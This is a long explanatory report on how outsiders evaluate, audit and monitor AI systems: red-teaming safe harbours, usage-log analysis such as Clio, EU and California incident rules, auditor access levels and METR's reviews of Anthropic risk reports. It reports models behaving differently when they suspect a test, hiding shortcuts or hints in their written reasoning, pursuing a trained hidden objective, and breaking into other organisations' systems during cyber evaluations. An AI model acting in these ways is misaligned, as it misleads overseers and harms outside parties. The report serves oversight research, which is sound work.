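Companies' terms of service often forbid automated questioning or attempts to get around a model's safeguards. A researcher who asks a chatbot when a state holds its primary will probably have no trouble. But one who tests whether it will explain how to make a weapon, or encourage a suicidal teenager, has to send the same messages as a person who wants the answer. The company may suspend the researcher's account, which would end a series of monthly tests, or threaten to sue, as Facebook did with the New York University researchers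 who studied its political advertising.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that companies make two voluntary promises to researchers who work in good faith and in the public interest. (Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave.) A legal safe harbour would protect them from legal action if they follow established rules for reporting security flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect them from losing their accounts.

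The difficult part is deciding who counts as acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues object that Meta and Anthropic reserved this decision for themselves, since a company could then withdraw protection from a researcher whose findings embarrassed it. Companies reasonably worry that a criminal could also claim to be doing research. An independent body could review research plans in advance, as university ethics boards do, though this would slow down a journalist who wants to test a new model on the day of its release. A company can also withdraw a voluntary promise of protection, and such a promise cannot prevent legal action by anyone else.

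### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognises it is being tested may behave differently, which may mislead outsiders about how it behaves in ordinary use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, reported that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

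A model may suspect that it is being tested without behaving differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses Anthropic's finding that such suspicion appeared to influence a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema criticises Anthropic for not estimating whether this influence made the model's behaviour look better or worse. Anthropic got its figures by examining activity inside the model, which nobody can do with query access alone.

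Outside auditors can make their tests harder for a model to detect by writing prompts that resemble ordinary use. A question about a polling place looks the same whether a voter or a researcher types it, so detection probably has little effect on election audits like those by States United. It is a more serious concern in tests that put a model in an elaborate invented situation to see whether it will deceive someone.

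## Observing real use through logs, usage data and incident reports

Outside testers have to guess what people ask a chatbot, while the company that runs it can look at its records. For each message, the company can store the text, the answer, the time and the model version. It can also store whether the model refused to answer, whether a filter flagged the conversation, and whether the user pressed thumbs-down or asked for another answer. If the model used tools, such as a web search or a calendar, the record can include each request and its result.

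Software engineers also use the term "observability" for their work with such records. They call a system observable if they can work out why it went wrong from its logs (lists of events) and traces (records of one request's path through the system). If a clinic's chatbot tells a patient to double a dose, for example, an engineer can use a trace to see whether the model misread the question or a search tool returned the leaflet for a different drug. Observability as a public principle requires that people outside the company can study such failures, so even excellent logs and traces don't provide it if only the company can see them.

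*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that researchers should get structured access to these engineering records. An interface for outsiders is increasingly feasible, according to the paper, because many companies already use monitoring tools with fairly standard formats. The records would settle some practical arguments. CDT gives the example of Google, which stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering election questions in 2024, shortly after researchers found that leading chatbots often got them wrong. Nobody outside Google could judge whether the block did more good than harm without knowing how many people had relied on Gemini for election information.

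Even complete logs leave out what happens after the conversation. CDT points out that the same request for an email demanding an unpaid sum could come from a fraudster or from someone too embarrassed to chase a friend for money.

### Agents and their records

AI agents take actions as well as answer questions, so a record of the conversation alone is not enough. An agent that books a medical appointment might log in to a clinic's website, send an email and pay a deposit. If something goes wrong, the clinic needs to know it was dealing with an agent, and somebody needs to be able to reconstruct what the agent did.

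*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposes ways to meet both needs. An agent identifier is a label that an agent presents to the people and services it deals with. A simple one would show the clinic only that the visitor was an AI agent, while a fuller one could also identify the system and whoever was responsible for it. An activity log records an agent's inputs and outputs, including its use of tools. The paper also discusses monitoring agents in real time, so that somebody can step in before the deposit is paid. It describes more and less intrusive versions of each measure, because a detailed log of an agent's work also records details of its user's life, and whoever holds many such logs gains a lot of power.

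The 2025 AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues, suggests that developers are far from providing this kind of visibility. It documented 30 prominent agents using public information and correspondence with their developers, most of whom shared little about safety testing or effects on society. For most of the agents, it found no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. A clinic that receives a strange booking may therefore not know that an agent made it or which company has the log. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes tracking AI use and agents online as inherently hard, and lists privacy among the main challenges.

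### How Clio works

Chatbot logs raise a serious privacy problem because people tell chatbots a lot of personal information. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) reports that 47% of survey respondents had used ChatGPT for health and wellness advice, 35% for personal finances and 27% for mental health support. Companies can't simply publish these conversations, but they can publish patterns in them.

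Anthropic's Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights, is a well-documented method of observing how people use AI. It turns a sample of conversations into a list of topics without analysts reading the conversations (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024). If a woman asks Claude whether her father, whom she names, can take a certain painkiller with his heart medicine, analysts might see a topic such as "drug interactions" but not her conversation.

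1. **Summarise.** A Claude model reads the conversation and answers a set question, such as what the user wanted, under instructions to omit private details. The summary might be "asks whether a painkiller is safe to take with heart medication". Clio can also record simpler facts, such as the language and the number of messages.
2. **Group.** Software turns each summary into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts them into *k* clusters. It assigns each summary to the nearest of *k* central points, moves each point to the average of its members, and repeats this until the clusters settle. The analyst chooses *k*, which may be in the thousands.
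3. **Drop small groups.** Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. It has to count accounts as well, because one person might have a hundred conversations about the same divorce. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from systems of this kind, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of a cut-off.
4. **Label.** A model reads some of the summaries in each remaining cluster and writes a title and description, such as "Check whether common medicines are safe together". It is again under instructions to leave out private details.
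5. **Check.** A model grades each description for privacy, and Clio removes any cluster whose description contains private information.

Clio then arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with "health" and work down to medicines. Tamkin and colleagues estimated the computing cost of analysing 100,000 conversations at $48.81, so a large company could easily afford to run the analysis every week.

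### How private are the results?

Anthropic defines private information broadly enough to cover information about a village of 100 people or a business of 15. When it audited a run on 5,000 conversations, it found no private information in the final clusters. This result is encouraging, but it is not a mathematical guarantee. Methods such as differential privacy can strictly limit how much any one person's data affects what is published, but Tamkin and colleagues explain that these methods are difficult to apply to descriptions in ordinary language.

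Statistics can also reveal withheld information. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. Clio has withheld the remaining category because it is too small, but anyone can work out that it contains one conversation. Anthropic counts this as harmful only if it helps someone learn about an identifiable person, group or organisation.

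Before releasing data in 2026, Anthropic gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users. They identified no one but linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project. As part of its response, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster. That would protect users better but hide more of what happens to small groups, such as people with a rare disease or speakers of a minor language. Outsiders have no way to request a different balance between privacy and visibility.

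Anthropic also uses Clio, with some of the protections turned off, to catch people who break its rules. In this mode it keeps the small clusters, skips the final privacy check and can link results to individual accounts, though only a few authorised employees can see them. In one case, Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts that were producing search-engine spam with Claude. Each conversation looked harmless, so checking them one by one would have missed the pattern. This is a good use of the tool, but it makes users' privacy depend on Anthropic's internal rules as well as on Clio's design.

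### What Clio can and cannot show

Clio is good at finding common uses that nobody thought to look for. In a million Claude conversations from 2024, the largest category it found was web and mobile app development, at just over 10%, and it also found clusters about interpreting dreams and running fantasy role-playing games. Tamkin and colleagues tested it on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew, and it assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy fell to 84% on invented conversations about harmful subjects.

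Clio drops small groups by design, so it misses rare events, such as a single case of a chatbot encouraging a suicidal user. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that Clio cannot establish what a user intended, what the user did next or that some kind of misuse never happens.

Clio's clusters are also a risky way to measure how often a chatbot misbehaves. Anthropic's 2026 guidance warns that two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and that the labels tend to make conversations sound worse than they are. Ordinary legal guidance, for example, may be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". If a researcher asks Claude what it did wrong in each conversation, it will find something wrong in all of them. Clio's high accuracy figures are for identifying topics, and Anthropic says they should not be cited in support of clusters about Claude's behaviour or users'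 emotions. To measure how common something is, Anthropic recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories instead.

### OpenAI's study and the public datasets

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's own study, sampled about 1.1 million conversations and took one message from each. Software removed personal details, and language models then sorted the messages into fixed categories by topic and purpose. Nobody on the research team read the messages. The study found that messages unrelated to work grew from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% a year later.

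This design lets researchers follow the same category over time, which is difficult when clusters change from run to run. But it misses anything its designers did not make a category for. It also leaves out some of the people the public might worry about most, including users who gave their age as under 18 and users who were not logged in.

Outsiders can read actual conversations in public datasets such as WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, each of which contains about a million. The users were on special websites rather than the normal products, which affected what they asked for. Tamkin and colleagues found many requests for image-generation prompts in WildChat and many attempts to test models' limits in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

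Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) instead paid people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories for a different paper with a similar title, *How People Use ChatGPT*.

| Source | What it covers | Who is missing or underrepresented | Can outsiders recheck the conversations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues | 1 million Claude conversations | Business customers; anyone whose topic falls in a small cluster | No |
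| Chatterji and colleagues | About 1.1 million ChatGPT messages | Business customers, declared under-18s, logged-out users, people who opted out of model training | No |
| WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M | About 1 million conversations each | People who use only the ordinary products | Yes |
| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | 202,590 ChatGPT conversations from 1,252 people | People unwilling to donate, and most people who don't do paid online tasks | Only under the researchers' release policy |

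Estimates of how people use generative AI can vary greatly with the source of the data. Chatterji and colleagues found that 4.2% of ChatGPT messages concerned computer programming, while an earlier Anthropic study put the share at 33% for Claude conversations that might relate to a job. The two products attract different users, but the percentages also have different bases, since the Claude study excluded conversations unrelated to work.

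Small percentages can also mislead. Chatterji and colleagues describe 1.9%, the share of messages about relationships and personal reflection, as fairly small. But people were sending ChatGPT about 2.6 billion messages a day by June 2025, so that share would be about 50 million a day. The figure also excludes users who said they were teenagers, and a message about a frightening symptom would probably count as a request for information or guidance.

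Roy Chowdhury and Garimella sorted the donated conversations with OpenAI's scheme, then used software to find topics separately for each country. The second method revealed health questions in India and Brazil and religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan, which OpenAI's scheme had hidden in broad categories. They also found that conversations in which people mainly expressed themselves had grown to roughly a fifth or more of the total in every country. OpenAI's estimate was 11%. Neither figure refutes the other, because OpenAI counted messages instead of conversations and covered users worldwide, while the donors were mostly young men, except in Brazil and Nigeria.

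OpenAI now publishes such statistics regularly. Its *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026. The dataset is much closer to continuous observation than a single paper is, but it omits business accounts and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

### Letting researchers ask the questions

A company that publishes usage statistics decides which questions to ask. A health authority cannot learn from OpenAI's study or Anthropic's how many people with chest pain ask a chatbot for advice, or how many of them it advises to go to hospital. The Center for Humane Technology, an American nonprofit, reported in August 2026 that almost every researcher it had consulted about AI's psychological and social effects had run into a lack of data.

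One of CDT's proposals was for companies to run queries for researchers, so that the conversations never leave the company. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes the company's spring 2026 pilot of this approach with research groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR. Each group wrote its own questions, and Anthropic ran them on about 250,000 conversations per group and handed over the resulting clusters and percentages. Anthropic could review the results only for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and material that might help people break its rules. It had no say in the conclusions and has published the data.

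The Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations, people gave Claude consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such tasks for themselves. Anthropic might never have looked for this result. However, Claude classified which tasks were consequential, and the researchers could not read the conversations to check its classifications.

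The pilot's main weakness was that questions that worked on WildChat, where the groups could practise and read everything, sometimes gave misleading results on real Claude conversations. Anthropic removed all the results of one Oxford question because it strongly suspected that the wording had confused the model. It also removed or edited 1.8% to 3.3% of the other clusters in each study and told the researchers why. Most of these clusters described how users had got around Claude's safeguards.

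The researchers had real freedom within the pilot, but only because Anthropic allowed it. Anthropic chose groups it already knew, paid for the analysis and will decide whether to continue. It found the process slow and expensive, mainly because of the legal and privacy reviews, so running such a programme costs more than Clio's low computing cost suggests. Researchers whom Anthropic turned down would have no one to appeal to. This is why Rieder and Hofmann wanted a legal right to data, which the EU has created for the largest platforms and search engines.

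### What the Digital Services Act has delivered

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms and search engines. Its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them. Leerssen (2024), in *Outside the Black Box*, interprets the law as a shift from explaining algorithms towards observability. The law gives researchers access to data and provides a public database of moderation decisions.

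Article 40(4) lets researchers request internal data to study "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or public health, once a national regulator has vetted them and their plans. Article 40(12) lets researchers without this vetting, including those at nonprofits, get data that is already publicly accessible on the service. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews harm news sites by taking away their readers. This is an early test of how well the law works for generative AI. States United could have used similar data when it studied the same product from the outside.

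When a platform removes or restricts something a user posted, it must state its reasons, and a copy of the statement goes into a database that anyone can search. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, analysed 439 million statements that eight platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and X, submitted over four months in 2023 and 2024. They found that platforms applied 99% of their decisions across the whole EU and European Economic Area, and made most of them automatically. Only TikTok, YouTube and X reported decisions that applied to particular countries.

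Nobody outside the companies could have established this before the law. The database also helped researchers catch a contradiction. X said in its submissions that it moderated entirely by hand, but acknowledged in its transparency reports that it used automated tools. Two disclosures about the same conduct were more useful than one because outsiders could compare them.

But the platforms fill in the database themselves, and they do not all do it the same way. The law also does not require them to report the language of a post. So although the database contains hundreds of millions of records, a researcher who suspects that automated moderation makes more mistakes in Maltese than in English cannot count on it to find out. As with the AI Act's training summaries, how useful the data is depends heavily on small choices about what companies must report.

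### Does the Act cover ChatGPT?

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot to receive such a status, according to Hajdari's *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reported that OpenAI has until the end of December to comply.

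The search function is clearly covered, so researchers should be able to study how ChatGPT selects and cites its sources. Coverage is less certain for chats that don't involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not for its private messages. They also see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If the Commission rejects that view, researchers may get very little data on what ChatGPT tells people who are thinking about suicide.

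The parts of the DSA that have worked best for social media may also do less for chatbots. The moderation database covers only online platforms, so designating ChatGPT as a search engine does not add its refusals to the database. The right to publicly accessible data is of little use when almost every conversation is private. Leerssen notes that observability policy already struggles to separate public from private speech on social media, where some groups and channels are semi-public. For chatbots, vetted access to aggregated results, like Anthropic's pilot but backed by law, seems the most promising compromise.

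### When companies must report an incident

Usage statistics show what is common, so the public needs another way to learn about rare and serious failures. Aviation has long relied on mandatory incident reports for this, and the AI Act and California's SB 53 both require them from developers of the most powerful models.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | An incident that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law | Harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control of a model, or theft of or tampering with its weights, that causes death or injury; a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk |
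| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; the Code of Practice sets 2 to 15 days for the first report | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Who receives it | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | California's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, an appropriate authority such as the police |
| What the public sees | No general right to see reports | Anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027 |

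Companies that have signed the Code have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. These periods begin when a company learns that its model was involved. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours.

Suppose a man dies of an asthma attack after a chatbot advises him to wait to see his doctor. Under the AI Act, the death could be reportable if the model contributed to it. In California, it would almost certainly not be reportable, because the case involves neither a catastrophe as SB 53 defines it nor a loss of control. In either place, the developer might never learn of the death, since its logs end when the man stops typing. His family or doctor would have to connect the death to the chatbot's advice and tell someone.

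The EU has opened other channels that do not depend on the developer. Members of the public and businesses that build on a model can now complain to the AI Office, and people who work with AI companies can report violations confidentially, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, proposes that companies also share warning signs before anything serious has happened. It notes that companies can see unusual patterns but have no mandate to investigate them, and that the independent monitors who do have this mandate lack the data. The proposal is based on how financial firms exchange signs of fraud without revealing customers' data or trade secrets. Because the sharing would be voluntary, it would probably work best for attacks by outsiders, which companies all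 want to stop, and worst for failures that embarrass the company reporting them.

### Who learned of the Hugging Face incident, and when

A difficult case for the incident-reporting rules arose in July 2026, when OpenAI models entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for millions of developers. Hugging Face was the first to disclose the security breach publicly, in mid-July, but readers of its announcement did not yet know that OpenAI was involved.

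On Tuesday 21 July, OpenAI announced that its own models had caused the breach. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026) reported that they were pre-release models whose cyber capabilities OpenAI had been evaluating. Moon's *OpenAI admits its models hacked Hugging Face on their own* (2026) reported that the two companies' announcements came a few days apart.

Two days after OpenAI's statement, Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, reported that the FBI had declined to comment and that others were calling for more transparency. Küstür (2026), in *OpenAI modelleri dört hizmete daha sızdı*, reported that by 30 July OpenAI had disclosed that the models had also reached accounts at four other services. Anyone relying on the first announcement would have underestimated the incident's spread.

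The full account came on 26 August, five weeks after OpenAI first acknowledged its role. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) appeared with a technical report and a separate investigation by METR. The disclosure was unusually thorough, and METR's involvement meant that the public did not have to rely on OpenAI alone, although OpenAI had controlled most of the timetable.

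Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from "a company blog post", as 高 reports. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. His complaint shows that one of the law's main authors could learn no more from official sources than a reader of OpenAI's website. The Office may still have received a report without his knowing, because such reports are confidential and do not go to members of Parliament.

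It was also unclear whether OpenAI was legally required to report the incident. The EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents already applied, but the AI Office could not enforce it until 12 days after OpenAI's announcement. The Act also mainly covers models on the EU market, and the models involved had not been released. OpenAI had signed the Code of Practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but it is debatable whether that deadline applies to a model still in testing. SB 53 would have required a report only if the incident met one of its narrow definitions, most of which require a death, an injury or a catastrophe.

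So neither law clearly guaranteed that a public authority would hear promptly about AI models breaking into another company's systems. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had occurred and which parts of the EU they had affected.

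## Giving auditors access beyond the public interface

An auditor with query access can count how often a medical chatbot tells people having asthma attacks to wait. To find out why, or whether the developer already knew, the auditor needs information that only the developer has. Several AI companies now give selected outsiders some of this information, on widely varying terms. People usually call this work auditing, which *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) defines as a structured and independent assessment of how well a system meets "applicable standards, regulations, and norms".

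### What each level of access adds

Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes release as a scale from fully closed to fully open. In between, a developer may release a model in stages, host it on a website, sell access through an API or let people download the weights. Solaiman's scale describes public access, and auditors' access falls on a separate scale because a developer can open a model to one auditor while keeping it closed to the public.

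| Access | A question it can help answer about a medical chatbot | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | How often does it miss an emergency? | The auditor learns how to get round its safeguards |
| Scores and fine-tuning | How close did it come to a different answer? Does it know things it refuses to say? | Scores can give away part of the model, and further training can remove its safeguards |
| Weights | Which inputs that nobody thought of make it fail, and what happens inside it when they do? | Theft of the model |
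| Documents and staff | Did the developer know about the failure, and what in the training might have caused it? | Leaks of trade secrets and users' conversations |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that query access is the minimum for an informative audit, since it provides concrete evidence about a particular system with less risk than stronger access. Its claim that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behavior in real use is too strong, because an API can leave out the app's system prompt and a model may behave differently if it detects a test. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors also need access to the model's inner workings and to information about how the developer built and deployed it.

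A language model computes a probability, or score, for every word that could come next. By the rule of three, an auditor who can only query a chatbot needs about 3,000 runs to be fairly sure of seeing a dangerous answer that it gives once in 1,000 times. An auditor who can also see the scores may be able to read that probability off a single run, at least where the answer depends on one word, such as "wait" instead of "hospital". But *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) used this kind of output to reconstruct an entire layer of two OpenAI models for less than $20.

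Fine-tuning helps an auditor distinguish a model that lacks a dangerous ability from one that has been trained to refuse. Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, bypassed the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten harmful examples for under 20 cents. If a little extra training gets a chatbot to explain how to produce a toxin, the knowledge was probably already in the model. The auditor must then keep others from getting the fine-tuned model, because it no longer has safeguards.

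An auditor with the weights can calculate how each small change to a prompt would alter the answer, and have software search for the prompts most likely to cause a failure. This is much more efficient than guessing. The auditor can also examine the model without the filters around it, which shows whether the model itself is safe or the filters are blocking its unsafe answers.

An experiment at Anthropic suggests that auditors find more when they have access beyond the public interface. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit supposed quirks in the software that scored its answers, such as giving higher scores to recipes that included chocolate. Four teams then looked for the model's hidden objective. The three with access to the weights and training data found it, but the one that could only query the model did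 not. Because only one team was limited to queries, its failure could have been bad luck. The successful teams could also search the training data, so access to the weights alone might not have been enough.

Access to a developer's documents and staff can help auditors find mistakes outside the model, which they could not discover by questioning it. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic cited a usage survey to argue that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. In a review published in May, METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, and that the survey was weak evidence anyway because of its small sample and wording. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests.

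Preparing material for an auditor can also lead a company to find problems it had missed. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while assembling material for METR, the company noticed a set of transcripts that its search had missed and that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

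Auditors can have access to a company's documents without having access to its model. An auditor who reads the company's internal reports but cannot examine the weights will learn a lot about what the company believes but have little chance to check it.

### Letting auditors in without letting the model out

If somebody steals a copy of a model's weights, the company cannot get it back. Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards that let an auditor study the model without taking a copy.

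A developer can protect a model's weights by technical means if it runs the auditor's work on its own computers. An auditor might ask for the activity in the model's middle layers while it answers 1,000 patients' questions, and receive those numbers but not the weights. The company can also limit how much data leaves the system, which makes it impractical to smuggle out a very large file. Physical safeguards include having auditors work in the company's offices on its equipment, and legal ones include confidentiality agreements.

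Auditors also have information to protect, mainly their test questions. A secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the owner cannot read, could protect the weights from the auditor and the questions from the developer.

An auditor who works on the company's machines has to trust that the model on them is the one the public uses. The developer could publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the public model's weights file, for the auditor to compare with the hash of the model being audited. A match would show that the weights were the same, but the system prompt and filters could still differ.

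The auditor's own security also matters. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys in March and used a substantial amount of credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but called both incidents near misses. A small nonprofit that holds secrets from several AI companies is an obvious target, which is a good reason to leave the most sensitive material on the companies' own systems.

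### Auditing the company, the model and the product

An auditor with every kind of access must still decide what to examine. Mökander and colleagues propose three layers of audit, each of which informs the others.

A governance audit examines the company that develops the model, including its procedures, quality management and who is accountable for what. For a medical chatbot, auditors might ask who can stop a release after a bad test result. A model audit tests the model's abilities and limitations after initial training but before anyone adapts it for a particular product. An application audit examines a finished product, such as a clinic's chatbot, and continues while people are using it. Auditors check whether the product works as intended and obeys the law, and whether it has harmful effects over time.

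The layers overlap. Biased training data, for example, falls under the governance audit if the company collected it carelessly, but its effects show up in the model audit. Ferrari's five-layer table covers only the foundation model, while this scheme also covers the company and the application.

Audits just before release can come too late, because companies use new models internally before releasing them. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, for example, had not yet reached the market. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) instead assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. In a progress report that June, METR argued that examining a company periodically was much more promising for risks of this kind than examining each model at release. It also said the depth of its access let it put a limit on the risk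 without the caveats it had needed before.

Mökander and colleagues deliberately leave open who should conduct audits and how to ensure that anyone acts on the results. Most current disputes are about those two questions.

### Evidence from inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. For each word it processes, the model produces long lists of numbers, called activations, and researchers look for patterns in them that go with particular ideas. One pattern might appear whenever the text concerns asthma, and another whenever the model is likely to be in a test. Auditors can then look for the testing pattern in a conversation where the model never mentions testing.

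Researchers can also suppress a pattern in a model's internal activity and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, reports that some kinds of misbehaviour became more common when researchers suppressed patterns related to being tested. This suggests that the model's good behaviour depended partly on detecting a possible test. But researchers choose the labels for these patterns and may get them wrong. For example, a pattern labelled "deception" may also respond to a novel about a liar. Current methods also explain only part of what happens in a model, so failing to find a worrying pattern is weak evidence that none exists.

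Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and auditors can read it without special tools. If a chatbot's reasoning includes a plan to tell a patient whatever will end the conversation fastest, an auditor can see the problem by reading it. Companies often show customers only a summary, so auditors may need special access to read the full text.

However, the reasoning a model writes out may omit what determined its answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton et al., 2025) tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Both models are old now, but the experiment shows why reasoning that looks innocent is weaker evidence than reasoning that contains an admission.

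Training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to its behaviour. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which Google meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts, but accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning as well. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An auditor who read only the reasoning would have greatly overestimated how much the model had improved. Google gives this as an example of why it does not normally penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

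An auditor has to know how the developer trained a model before deciding how much to believe the model's reasoning. The auditor cannot determine this from the model's text, so they need training records or an explanation from the developer's staff.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concerns misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. It claimed that the models probably could not do much harm in secret, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that Anthropic would probably catch or limit many of the harmful things a misaligned model might try. The report lists several limitations and includes a review by Claude, although Claude's own trustworthiness is in question.

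In October, three METR researchers assessed one section of Anthropic's risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They describe their review as "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained material that the public version left out. Anthropic could have demanded redactions or vetoed the review, but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but did not alter any conclusions.

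Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had claimed. But their main reason was that the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not that Anthropic's training had made them trustworthy or that its safeguards would stop them. This reason is much less comforting because it weakens as models become more capable.

They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. If the methods would have missed it, a reassuring result from them is weak evidence that the risk is low.

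A pass is weaker evidence of safety if the tests often miss harmful hidden aims. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 10% chance that a model has such aims, and that a model without them passes the tests 99% of the time. If the tests catch nine out of ten models with such aims, a pass lowers the chance to about 1%. If they catch only one in ten, perhaps because the models recognise the tests, a pass lowers it to about 9%.

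METR had raised this problem in its March review of an earlier Anthropic report. It disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment tests were, and warned that a model's awareness of being tested might have weakened their results. Anthropic acknowledges in its August report that this awareness may be more common than it believes.

Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led METR's reviewers to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public can now learn of this conclusion but cannot read the examples to judge it for themselves.

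### More access and more redactions

Five days before METR published that review, Anthropic promised a METR team much deeper, "employee-like access" in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic gave up its veto over what METR publishes. It can still demand redactions in certain categories, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

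METR published two more reviews on 5 November, both based on far more than the internal report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but METR thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that in its public report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public statement was not false, since Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but a reader would have thought the company was much more certain than it was.

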